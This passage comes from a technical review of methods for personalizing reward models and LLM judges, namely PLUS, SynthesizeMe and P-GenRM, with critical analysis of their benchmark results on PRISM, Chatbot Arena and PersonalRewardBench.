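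AlignXplore+ also learns to revise a summary when new choices arrive, so it does not have to reread the whole history. An early summary earns credit for its own predictions and for those of the summaries that build on it:

R(early) = r(early) + γ · average of r(updated),

where r is the reward for a single prediction and γ sets how much the later ones count. This discourages summaries that predict the next choice well but leave out details that will matter later. Across nine benchmarks, most of them broader than choosing between chatbot replies, its average score was 75.1%, or 4.2 points higher than that of a general-purpose model with 20 billion parameters.

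Model size alone doesn't explain PLUS's lead. PLUS uses a 3-billion-parameter summarizer in addition to the reward model, so Nam and colleagues tested whether larger reward models could match it when given the raw comparisons. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 61–62% on P2 and about 59% on P4, still below PLUS with two 3-billion-parameter models.

PLUS's accuracy was almost the same when the summarizer received only the prompts and chosen replies, without the rejected ones, at 68.3% on P2 and 62.5% on P4. Nam and colleagues point out that ordinary chatbot users see one reply at a time and rarely choose between two. However, the simulated user in this test had picked each of these replies over an alternative. An ordinary conversation history would also include replies that the user disliked, and nothing would mark them as such.

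The researchers also tested telling the models which four qualities users typically care about, without saying which ones mattered to a given user. This raised PLUS's accuracy by about one point on each dataset but didn't help the in-context model. The hint might be more useful to an untrained summarizer such as GPT-4o, since picking one quality from a list of four is much easier than working out which qualities to look for.

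### Real users

For PRISM, Nam and colleagues trained on about 20,000 comparisons from 1,000 participants, with three past comparisons as context. They tested the models on new conversations with those participants and on 308 people not included in training. Distributional preference learning makes the same prediction for every user, so it is a second baseline without personalization.

| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
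|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| In-context examples | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Untrained summary | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| Participants' own ratings | 62.6% | 62.3% |

For seen users, PLUS was 3.1 points more accurate than the shared model but only 1.1 points more accurate than distributional preference learning, the better of the two unpersonalized models. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so the advantage over the shared model might be real, but the advantage over distributional preference learning could easily be chance.

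The last row comes from a reward model that was given participants' ratings of how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, and it did no better than PLUS. On UltraFeedback the stated preference determines every choice, but real people's stated values evidently leave much of their behaviour unexplained, so these ratings do not set an upper limit on performance in the same sense.

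For unseen users, both unpersonalized models beat every personalized one, and PLUS scored 3.2 points below the shared model. Nam and colleagues suggest that the unpersonalized models did well by predicting what the majority would choose, and they blame the dataset for being too small for such varied users. But a personalized model can also learn majority preferences, so it should not have to do worse.

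A more likely explanation is overfitting. Training the summarizer raised accuracy from 61.3% to 62.9% for seen users and lowered it from 62.3% to 59.7% for unseen ones. Both changes could be due to chance, but they are also what we would expect if the models had partly learned to recognize the 1,000 participants. If so, a service with new customers would do better to ignore the summary, at least with this amount of training data.

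### Using the summaries with other models

A user vector works only with the model that trained alongside it, whereas any language model can take a summary as input. Nam and colleagues tested this by giving PLUS summaries of PRISM participants to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which acted as LLM judges without further training:

| Test conversations | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
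|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen users, about values | 65.7% | 77.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Seen users, controversial topics | 52.2% | 73.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| New users | 65.9% | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

GPT-4o improved by nearly 21 points on controversial topics. GPT-4.1 gained about three points for seen users and none for new ones. Each row covers roughly 300 conversations, so the margin of error is about ±5 points and GPT-4.1's gains may not be real.

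The pattern suggests that the summaries may have given GPT-4o information about people's preferences in general. For new users, GPT-4o with a summary was still slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 without one. The published examples of PRISM summaries are also quite similar to one another. They describe users who like detailed explanations, balanced treatment of contested questions, or claims backed by evidence, which most participants would probably like. Such descriptions could help a weak judge recognize good replies without identifying anyone's particular taste, and they would add little for a judge that could already recognize them.

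Comparing the judge's accuracy with the right participant's summary and with another participant's would show whether the gain depends on the individual. He et al. ran this kind of test on raw examples and found a gain of a few points from using the right person's choices, but there is no such control for PLUS.

Nam and colleagues also had the GPT models write new replies for unseen participants, with and without a summary. The reward model based on participants' own ratings scored the personalized reply higher 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1. No person judged the replies, and the reward model predicted unseen participants' real choices only 62.3% of the time. Some replies also mentioned the user's preferences, such as the importance the user places on safety. A reward model given those preferences might favour such remarks, but a person might find them odd.

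*POPI* (2025) pursues the same kind of reuse, with a summarizer that also learns by reinforcement learning and whose summaries work with unmodified commercial models. Its proposed next step is further joint training that keeps the summaries transferable, which suggests a tension between joint training and transferability. A summarizer that adapts more closely to one reward model may write summaries that are less useful to other models. PLUS's transfer to GPT-4o and its result on new animals are evidence that its summaries are not just a code that only its own reward model can use. But neither test used UltraFeedback, where training the summarizer helped most.

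### How much two or four user types favour a short summary

The UltraFeedback tests suit written summaries for three reasons. They have only two or four kinds of user, so a perfect summary of a P2 user only needs to convey one of two words. The relevant qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, already have common names. Each user cares about the same quality in every conversation, so the summarizer loses nothing by ignoring the topic.

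Real preferences can be much harder to summarize. Some depend on the topic. For example, a user may want long answers about history but short ones about cooking, and PLUS's instructions to ignore topics would make that preference harder to capture in a summary. Other preferences are hard to put into words, such as a liking for a certain rhythm of prose.

Wang and colleagues included a dataset of this harder kind, a version of PersonalLLM whose simulated users mix the scores of several reward models. PLUS barely beat guessing there, with 50.7% accuracy using the smaller reward model and 50.8% using a 1-billion-parameter one. In-context examples reached 51.1% and 56.0%, though the second figure varied a lot between training runs. These results are consistent with summaries working poorly for preferences that have no simple description. But PLUS also did badly on P2 in the same experiments,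 so the type of user can't fully explain the results.

In Nam and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback and PRISM, PLUS never received more than four comparisons. Four comparisons fit easily into a model's context, but they can't reveal a complicated set of preferences in any format. A summary should lose the most detail when a user has made dozens of varied choices, but raw examples also take a lot of compute and become hard for a model to use at that length. The tests don't cover histories that long, so they don't show which format works better for them.

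## SynthesizeMe: written personas checked against held-out choices

SynthesizeMe (Ryan et al., 2025) leaves the language model's weights unchanged, whereas PLUS needs reinforcement learning to find out which details belong in a summary. SynthesizeMe has the model guess why a person made each choice and keeps the guesses that lead to correct predictions. It then produces a prompt for an LLM judge, containing a written persona and some of the user's past choices.

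### From guesses to a persona

SynthesizeMe builds the prompt in three steps.

1. The judge looks at one past comparison at a time, without knowing which reply the user picked. It makes up to three guesses about the person's tastes and predicts the choice. SynthesizeMe keeps the reasoning if the prediction is right and discards it otherwise. It does this for ten random subsets of the user's comparisons, then keeps the set of reasons that best helps the judge predict other choices, held back for this check.
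2. A language model reads the surviving reasons and writes a persona, usually a paragraph long.
3. The judge repeats the search from step 1 with the persona in its prompt. The set of correctly predicted choices that works best on the held-back ones supplies the examples.

The examples in the final prompt include the judge's reasoning. Up to four more can appear without any.

In the running example, the judge might guess that someone asking about kettles wants quick instructions, and pick the shorter reply. For the question about sleep, it might guess that the person wants evidence, and pick the reply with a source. Both predictions are right, so SynthesizeMe keeps both reasons. For the question about running and knees, the judge might again guess that the person wants evidence, and pick the longer, sourced reply. The user picked the brief one, so SynthesizeMe discards that reason. The resulting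 persona might then include the user's preference for quick answers with sources, but omit that brevity matters more to the user than sources.

This could happen often. The judge has no information about the user in step 1, so the choices it predicts correctly will mostly be those that fit its default standard for a good reply. The choices it gets wrong can reveal more about the user, and the examples without reasoning may restore some of them.

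Most users also have too few choices to check either the reasons or the examples reliably. Ryan and colleagues set aside 20% of each user's comparisons, which is one or two for the median Arena user and about four for the median PRISM participant. SynthesizeMe also doesn't reject a persona that predicts badly. The model writes one persona per user, and step 3 only looks for the best examples to go with it.

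### Tuning the instruction on other users

Ryan and colleagues also tested the instruction for writing personas itself. They used an optimizer that generates 20 candidate instructions and 20 sets of sample personas, then searches for the combination that most improves a judge's predictions for a separate group of PRISM participants. They ran this search only on PRISM and used the winning instructions on Chatbot Arena as well.

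The winning instructions are odd. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's instruction is to imagine that it is a detective investigating a series of eerie events. The 70B model's instruction is to acknowledge the user's "struggles with pessimism and hopelessness", and it also mentions art, social justice and environmental issues. These details probably came from one person's conversations, although the same instruction applies to every user.

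Details from an instruction can also end up in other people's personas. One PRISM participant had talked about kale salad, a television series about Wrexham's football club, and organized religion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona for this participant mentions art and "creating positive change", which both appear in the 70B model's instruction. An instruction can evidently raise average accuracy and still add details that have little to do with the user.

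### How PersonalRewardBench selects its questions

Many comparisons can't test personalization, because one reply is plainly better or the question has a single right answer. PersonalRewardBench is meant to keep only the comparisons where taste matters. The similarly named *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a different dataset. It pairs replies of equal general quality that differ in how well they meet one user's needs.

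Ryan and colleagues applied three filters to Chatbot Arena and PRISM:

| After this filter | Arena comparisons (users) | PRISM comparisons (users) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| User has at least five comparisons | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Question and replies leave room for taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Language models disagree about the better reply | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

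The second filter used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether two reasonable people could disagree about which reply is better. "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" passes, while a request to sort seven numbers does not. The model's labels matched the researchers' 83% of the time.

For the last filter, five language models judged each pair in both orders, and Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which all five agreed. This gets rid of nonsensical replies and accidental clicks. But it keeps the pairs on which language models disagree, and people may not disagree on the same ones. The models could also disagree because two replies are nearly equal in quality.

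The filter makes the benchmark especially hard for LLM judges because it removes the pairs that are easy for them. One of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, is also a judge in the main test. Cai and colleagues filtered PRISM only by how many conversations each participant had. They measured 63.7% for SynthesizeMe with an 8B judge, about eight points higher than its score on PersonalRewardBench. Their shared reward model scored 64.4%.

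Ryan and colleagues reserve half of the users for testing, 89 on Arena and 378 on PRISM. They sort each user's conversations by time. The first 50% of the comparisons are available as context, the next 20% are for SynthesizeMe's checks, and the final 30% are the test. Testing on the latest conversations limits the kind of overlap that may have inflated FSPO's result on PRISM.

### Personas alone against examples alone

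Ryan and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately. In the last two rows, the smaller models write personas using the instruction the optimizer found for the 70B model. The "running notes" imitate ChatGPT's memory feature. A language model writes one to five observations after each interaction, without any check on whether they predict anything.

| Information about the user | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
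|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Running notes | 52.3% | 58.1% | 57.6% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Persona | 50.9% | 57.4% | 53.7% | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 53.2% | 55.1% | 62.0% | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 52.5% | 57.9% | 62.0% | 51.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Persona, 70B's instruction | 54.8% | 59.2% | – | 52.2% | 55.0% | – |
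| Persona and examples, 70B's instruction | 54.8% | 61.6% | – | 52.1% | 55.2% | – |

The judges' reported 95% intervals, about ±4 points on Arena and ±1.25 on PRISM, may be too narrow. The intervals for fine-tuned reward models on the same benchmark are as wide as expected for about 280 Arena pairs and 3,000 PRISM pairs, but the judges' intervals imply twice as many. This is probably because each judge saw every pair in both orders and the two verdicts were counted as separate items. If so, the judges' real margins could be as wide as ±5.7 points on Arena and ±1.8 on PRISM.

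With the 70B model, all the improvement came from the examples. They beat the persona by 8.3 points on Arena and 3.9 on PRISM, and both differences exceed even the wider margins. The persona alone scored below the judge with no information on both datasets, though these differences could be due to chance. Adding the persona to the examples made no difference on Arena and lowered the score by 0.8 points on PRISM, which is also within the margin.

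Ryan and colleagues report that SynthesizeMe gains up to 4.4 points on Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The Arena figure is the 70B model's lead over running notes, and examples alone produce the same lead. The PRISM figure comes from a prompt with examples and no persona. These results undercut the usual description of SynthesizeMe as a persona method.

Personas look more useful with the 8B model. On Arena, its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.4% with a persona it wrote using its own instruction, to 59.2% using the 70B model's instruction, and to 61.6% when examples were added. The total gain of 7.9 points is probably real, but the individual steps are too small to separate from chance. On PRISM, the full prompt gained 2.4 points, which is borderline. A small model may have more trouble working out a preference from examples, and so benefit more from having it stated in words. That explanation fits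 the 8B results, but the 3B model gained almost nothing from either examples or personas.

Ryan and colleagues write that the best SynthesizeMe prompt includes examples in all six settings, but with the 3B model on PRISM, the persona alone scored 52.2%, slightly above the full prompt's 52.1%. In the same setting, a judge given only the participant's demographic details, such as age, religion and education, scored 55.0%, higher than any version of SynthesizeMe. With the larger models, past choices were more useful than demographics.

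The comparison between text and examples doesn't fully separate the two, because the examples include the judge's written reasons for each choice. A reason such as "this person prefers a direct answer" is already a kind of summary. Ryan and colleagues did not test the selected examples without these reasons.

*P-GenRM* (2026), which introduces a rival method, reran the benchmark five times and included a judge with the user's raw preference history in its prompt. On Arena, SynthesizeMe beat the raw history by 2.5 points with an 8B model and 4.5 with a 70B one. On PRISM, it was 1.5 points worse with the 8B model and 1.1 better with the 70B. The standard errors are about two points on Arena and between half a point and one point on PRISM, so none of these differences is conclusive. SynthesizeMe's guessing and checking takes many model calls per user but has no clear advantage over putting the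 raw history in the prompt.

It is also uncertain how much of the gain depends on using the right person's examples. Any user's choices might teach a judge what Arena visitors generally like, and Ryan and colleagues did not test the judge with another user's examples. In a study by He and colleagues that ran this control on different data, a judge given other people's examples was no more accurate than one given none. This makes it more plausible that SynthesizeMe's examples convey something personal, although some prompts in that study also contained records of mouse clicks, which lowered accuracy.

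### How personal are the personas?

Before they began, PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each persona strongly matched this statement. Personas from the 3B, 8B and 70B models strongly matched it 26.5%, 50.2% and 56.1% of the time.

When SynthesizeMe paired personas with a random participant's statement instead, those from the two larger models still matched 46–47% of the time. So more than four-fifths of the 70B model's matches would have happened with a stranger's persona. The 70B model's advantage over random pairing is statistically significant, but the 8B model's is not. The personas contain some information about the individual, but most of their content would fit many people.

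Three models wrote sample personas from the same choices by the participant with the kale salad. The 3B model wrote that the person values "helpful and informative responses", which could describe anyone. The other two personas are nearly opposite on length. The 8B model described someone who puts practicality above elaborate detail, while the 70B model described someone who appreciates detailed information.

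Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a more specific persona, in which the participant dislikes generalities and disclaimers about being an AI. A judge could use that to tell two replies apart. If it is true of this participant, it would be a preference that few people would think to state.

A clustering tool sorted the Arena users' personas into 13 overlapping themes. The largest were analytical depth, with 93 personas, and structured information, with 82. Only eight personas mentioned humour. Arena users may be this alike, but a model that has to describe someone from only a few choices can also list qualities that nearly everyone likes. This also seemed to happen in PLUS's summaries of PRISM participants.

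### Trained reward models on the same benchmark

Ryan and colleagues also trained GPO, VPL and PAL on PersonalRewardBench, and fine-tuned a shared reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They did not run VPL or PAL with the 70B model because of hardware limits. The SynthesizeMe row reports the result from its best prompt in each setting, which slightly overstates its performance.

| Method | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
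|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 58.1% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | – | 58.3% | 58.2% | – |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | – | 56.8% | 54.2% | – |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 54.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Shared reward model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Shared model plus personas | 69.0% | 67.3% | 72.2% | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
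| Shared model plus personas and examples | 66.6% | 69.7% | 72.2% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

The intervals for VPL, PAL and the shared model are about ±5.5 points on Arena and ±1.7 on PRISM. GPO's are about ±4 on Arena and ±1.25 on PRISM.

The ranking of the personalized methods depends on the dataset. With the 8B model on Arena, SynthesizeMe led GPO and PAL by 4.9 points. Ryan and colleagues emphasize this lead, but it is within the margin of error. On PRISM, VPL beat SynthesizeMe by 3.0 points, which is outside the margin of error. But VPL, like GPO, may have gained by learning what PRISM participants generally like. PAL had only two prototypes in these tests, which left little room for individual differences.

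The shared reward model uses no information about the user, but it beat every personalized method in every setting. With the 8B model, it scored 68.3% on Arena and 64.3% on PRISM. It led the best of GPO, VPL and PAL by 11.6 points on Arena and 6.1 on PRISM, both well outside the margins of error. Its 9.1-point lead over SynthesizeMe on PRISM was also well outside the margins, but its 6.7-point lead on Arena could be due to chance. In the reruns by *P-GenRM*, the 8B shared model again led GPO, VPL and PAL, by at least nine points on Arena and five on PRISM.

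The shared model had far more training data. It needs no context comparisons, so Ryan and colleagues could train it on the unfiltered datasets, which have 23,025 comparisons from Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. The filtered data contain only 23 training users on Arena and 280 on PRISM. At the average number of comparisons per user, 23 Arena users would supply about 235 comparisons, roughly a hundredth of what the shared model received. The result shows that a developer with plenty of unsorted comparisons should start by fine-tuning a shared model, as Ryan and colleagues also recommend. Because the amounts of data differed so much, it doesn't show that user vectors are worse than no user information when both models learn from the same data.

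The last two rows of the table show whether SynthesizeMe improves this stronger baseline. Ryan and colleagues added the personas, or the personas and examples, to the reward model's input during training and testing. The better of the two versions beat the shared model in three of six settings, by at most 1.4 points, and all the gains were within the margin of error. On PRISM, the 8B model scored 1.2 points lower with personas and 1.6 points lower with personas and examples.

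This test was also imperfect, because many users had made too few choices to build a persona from. Only 18% of the Arena training comparisons and 59% of the PRISM ones included a SynthesizeMe prompt, so the reward model had limited training in using them.

### Moving personas to other models

A developer could use an expensive model to write each persona once and a cheap one to judge responses, or the reverse. Ryan and colleagues tested this by building complete prompts, with personas and examples, on one model and giving them to another.

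The choice of judge model mattered most. Prompts transferred well between models larger than 3B, and weaker models often wrote prompts that were good enough for stronger judges. GPT-4o-mini was the best judge on PRISM and benefited even from prompts built by the 3B Llama model. On Arena, the 70B judge's performance depended heavily on which model had built the prompt. The prompts always contained examples, which any judge can use directly, so these tests don't show how well the personas alone transfer.

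The instruction for writing personas also transfers from the 70B model to the 8B model. When the 8B model used the 70B model's instruction instead of its own, its full prompt improved by 3.7 points on Arena and 1.9 on PRISM. The instruction comes with sample personas, so the 8B model may have benefited more from having good examples to imitate than from the wording.

Ryan and colleagues then tried SynthesizeMe with seven models from other families, all of which date from 2024 or 2025 and are now well out of date:

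| Judge | Arena, default | Arena, SynthesizeMe | PRISM, default | PRISM, SynthesizeMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 55.1% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7% | 63.9% | 56.3% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2% | 64.7% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9% | 61.8% | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.2% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
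| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 66.4% | 56.5% | 57.8% |

SynthesizeMe helped in 12 of 14 cases. The Qwen results are averages over five runs, and three of the six Qwen gains are statistically significant. The GPT and Gemini results come from single runs, and their differences on Arena are all within the margin of error. The PRISM gains are small, between 0.5 and 2.8 points, but all seven models improved, which would be unlikely if the prompts carried no useful information.

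The two losses were on Arena, with the strongest judges. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the Gemini 2.5 models on the public Arena data, which could have exposed them to many of the answers. Or strong judges may have less to gain, as with GPT-4.1 and PLUS's summaries. But in *P-GenRM*'s tests, OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, improved from 64.5% to 67.7% on Arena and from 56.3% to 58.5% on PRISM, though the Arena gain is within the margin of error.

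On PRISM, even the stronger judges scored below the 8B shared reward model. Every judge in the table, from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 55% and 57% without user information. The best result with SynthesizeMe was GPT-4o-mini's 58.9%, still more than five points below the shared model. On Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% without user information, almost the same as the shared model and higher than any judge with a SynthesizeMe prompt.

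## P-GenRM: a new profile written for every question

SynthesizeMe gives the judge the same persona with every question, although a user's preferences can depend on the topic. P-GenRM, which researchers at Alibaba published in February 2026, writes a new profile each time it compares two replies, so the profile can depend on the question. It combines all three ways of representing a user. Raw comparisons go into the prompt, the model turns them into a written profile, and an embedding of that profile helps find similar users.

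### From three choices to a score

The name stands for Personalized Generative Reward Model. A generative reward model writes out an assessment and ends it with a score for each reply, whereas the trained reward models described so far output only a number. P-GenRM's input consists of three random comparisons from the user's history, the new question and the two replies. The model then writes four things in order:

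1. a profile of the user that applies to the current question
2. scoring criteria, with weights that add up to 100
3. a mark from 1 to 10 for each reply on each criterion
4. the weighted average of each reply's marks, which is its score.

For the question about tax returns in the running example, the end of the assessment might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Brief reply, no source | Longer reply, one source |
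|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| Sources | 40 | 3 | 9 |
| Score | | 6.6 | 6.0 |

The model would predict that the user prefers the brief reply. With weights of 50 and 50, the scores would be 6.0 and 6.5, and it would predict the opposite. The evidence for the higher weight on brevity is choice 4, and a random selection of three of the four choices would omit it a quarter of the time.

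P-GenRM calculates the same weighted sum as a low-rank reward model, but its criteria have names, and both the criteria and their weights can change with the question.

In a published example, the criteria and weights changed only a little between questions. One PRISM participant asked for music recommendations and, in another conversation, whether people are responsible for their immoral actions. Helpfulness had a weight of 30 both times. For the moral question, factuality and fluency gained five points each, and "philosophical engagement" replaced creativity and diversity. The weights also didn't follow from the analysis above them, according to which the participant cared much more about values on ethical topics. The weight for values was 5 for the moral question, down from 10 for music.

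Criteria as broad as helpfulness may not reveal much about a person, because the model still has to decide which reply is more helpful. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what PRISM participants said they cared about with the replies they rated highly. Participants' written requests for shorter or longer answers, even those from earlier conversations, predicted how strongly they favoured longer replies, whereas their relative priorities among qualities such as factuality and creativity did not. A profile that mentions a wish for shorter answers is therefore probably more useful than one that divides 100 points among general qualities.

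### Training in three stages

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B. In the first stage, they had OpenAI's o3 write example assessments, filtered out the unsuccessful ones, and trained Llama to imitate the rest.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, as PLUS does, but compares each assessment's reward with the average for several assessments of the same pair. The reward is

R = 0.5 · process + 1.0 · outcome.

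The outcome reward is 1 if the reply the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. The process reward is a language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how well the assessment covers the user's stated preferences. If the user has stated none, a language model infers some from the user's past choices. Formatting errors carry a penalty of 0.1.

With only two replies to choose from, a poor assessment leads to the right choice half the time by luck, so the outcome alone is a noisy signal. The process reward helps separate good assessments from lucky ones. A correct prediction that covers 80% of the stated preferences earns 1.4, and one that covers 20% earns 1.1. A wrong prediction earns at most 0.5, so good coverage doesn't make up for a wrong answer.

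In the last stage, the researchers gradually increase the share of difficult pairs. They also drop the process reward, which gives the model more freedom to find criteria that work on those pairs.

*P-GenRM* reports accuracy on PersonalRewardBench after each step:

| Training | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Imitating o3's assessments | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| … then process reward only | 69.1% | 60.9% |
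| … then outcome reward only | 70.2% | 62.7% |
| … then both rewards | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| … then harder pairs | 72.7% | 65.3% |

Imitating o3 accounted for most of the improvement on Arena, while reinforcement learning contributed more on PRISM. The process reward alone raised accuracy by 2.3 points on Arena and 3.9 on PRISM, although it doesn't depend on which reply the user chose. Adding it to the outcome reward raised accuracy by about one point, which is within the margin of error. The last stage added about 1.5 points on each dataset, but it also involved more training, and the researchers did not test the same amount of extra training on ordinary pairs.

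The ablations also leave out the most informative control, a model trained the same way without any information about the user. This control matters because both o3's examples and the outcome reward can teach a model what people in general prefer.

### Results on PersonalRewardBench

With 8-billion-parameter models, the P-GenRM researchers' five runs gave these averages:

| Method | Arena | PRISM |
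|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| LLM judge with raw history | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| LLM judge with P-GenRM's instructions, untrained | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Shared reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Shared model plus SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one profile | 72.7% | 65.3% |
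| P-GenRM, averaging 24 profiles | 75.9% | 68.1% |

In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, no personalized method clearly beat the shared model. With a single profile, P-GenRM beats it by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. The published standard errors measure variation between runs, not the uncertainty from the limited number of test pairs. With about 280 Arena pairs and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' hits and misses, the paired margin of error is about ±5.4 points, so the Arena lead is borderline. The PRISM lead is probably real but small. Averaging increases the leads to 8.7 points on Arena and 4.8 on PRISM, both outside the margins of error.

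Increasing P-GenRM from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised its scores by less than one point, to 73.4% on Arena and 66.2% on PRISM. The shared model with 70 billion parameters scored 71.1% and 63.4%.

The researchers also grouped the PRISM comparisons by similar profiles and weighted each group equally, so that common tastes did not dominate. P-GenRM's accuracy barely changed, at 65.2%, while the 70B shared model's fell almost three points to 60.6%. A model that follows the majority would be expected to lose accuracy here, but the groups come from P-GenRM's own profiles, so the test may favour P-GenRM.

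These groups contain 155 comparisons on average, or about 7,700 in total if there were 50 groups. Ryan and colleagues' PRISM test set had only about 3,000 comparisons, all from each person's latest conversations. The two teams may therefore have split the data differently, which could allow more overlap between a user's context comparisons and the test.

Two further experiments give weaker evidence. One used *LaMP-QA*, a set of personal questions from online forums. The researchers had reward models rank six language models by the quality of their answers, then compared these rankings with one based on scores from three language models, two of which were among the six. P-GenRM's rank correlation, averaged over three categories, was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters. With only six models to rank, swapping two neighbours in one category changes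 that category's correlation by 0.057, so the lead amounts to a single swap. Ranking models by their overall performance also gives little evidence about individual taste.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained an 8B chatbot on P-GenRM's scores. Language models rated how well its replies suited each user. The average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 on a five-point scale, above the 3.16 of a 70B model without this training. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the shared model's scores, so the improvement may not come from personalization.

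### Fixed and per-question profiles

To test whether profiles should depend on the question, the researchers gave P-GenRM's instructions to general-purpose models without training them, and compared the results with SynthesizeMe's fixed personas:

| Judge | Profile | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 61.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed (SynthesizeMe) | 62.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Per question | 64.2% | 58.0% |
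| o3 | None | 64.5% | 56.3% |
| o3 | Fixed (SynthesizeMe) | 67.7% | 58.5% |
| o3 | Per question | 69.1% | 63.9% |

Per-question profiles did better in all four comparisons, and also with the 8B and 70B Llama models. On Arena, the four judges gained 1.1 to 2.4 points over SynthesizeMe. Each gain is within the margin of error, but all four have the same sign. The gains on PRISM were larger, at 1.7 to 5.4 points.

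But the two prompts differ in other ways. P-GenRM's instructions require explicit weights and a calculation, which could improve a judge's decisions even with a fixed profile. A cleaner test would keep the instructions the same and supply a profile written for another of the user's questions. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would not come from adapting the profile to the question.

### Averaging profiles and borrowing from similar users

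P-GenRM writes a somewhat different assessment each time it runs. In the running example, three runs might give brevity weights of 50, 60 and 70. The brief reply would then trail by 0.5 points in the first run and lead by 0.6 and 1.7 in the others, for an average lead of 0.6. Averaging reduces the effect of one unlucky set of weights, but it can't add evidence beyond the three comparisons that every run uses.

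The other half of the test-time step draws on similar users. Beforehand, an embedding model converts the written profiles into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into 50 groups, each with a central vector called a prototype. Further training adjusts the prototypes to help predict the reply a user prefers, given the question and the user's past choices. Two penalties keep each prototype close to the centre of its group and to its previous position.

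For a new comparison, P-GenRM finds the prototype nearest to the user's profile and selects the most similar users in that group. It scores both replies again with each of those users' choices and profiles in place of the user's own. A reply's final score is

(average over the user's own m profiles) + (average over n similar users' profiles).

The two averages have equal weight regardless of m and n. With 16 of the user's own profiles and eight from similar users, each profile from a similar user therefore has twice the weight of each of the user's own.

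| Profiles averaged | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 own | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 own | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 16 own | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 8 own, 8 borrowed | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 16 own, 8 borrowed | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own, 16 borrowed | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 borrowed | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The last row is the closest these experiments come to testing a model with the wrong person's choices. Replacing eight of the user's own profiles with eight borrowed ones lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on Arena and 8.1 on PRISM, even though P-GenRM had selected the most similar people it could find. This is good evidence that its predictions depend on the individual. However, the borrowed profiles may have been written for other questions, which could explain part of the drop.

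Borrowed profiles are also a poor substitute for a shared reward model. They did about as well on Arena but were 5.6 points worse on PRISM. P-GenRM evidently follows the profile it receives even when most people would prefer the other reply. It needs some of the user's own choices to find similar users, so borrowing can't help someone who has made none. With a single choice, its accuracy on Arena was only 59.8%.

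Supplementing a user's own profiles with borrowed ones may help slightly. Eight own and eight borrowed profiles beat 16 own ones by about one point on each dataset, and adding eight borrowed profiles to 16 own ones gained 2.1 points on Arena and 1.4 on PRISM. But 32 own profiles did almost as well as the best mixture, and all these differences are within the margin of error. The mixture's clearest advantage is that it needs 24 assessments instead of 32.

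Going from eight borrowed profiles to 16 lowered accuracy by more than three points, to slightly below the accuracy with a single profile. The researchers take this as a sign of how personal the task is. On Arena, which has only 131 users, P-GenRM may instead have run out of similar people. That explanation is less convincing for PRISM, which has 720 users and showed an equally large drop.

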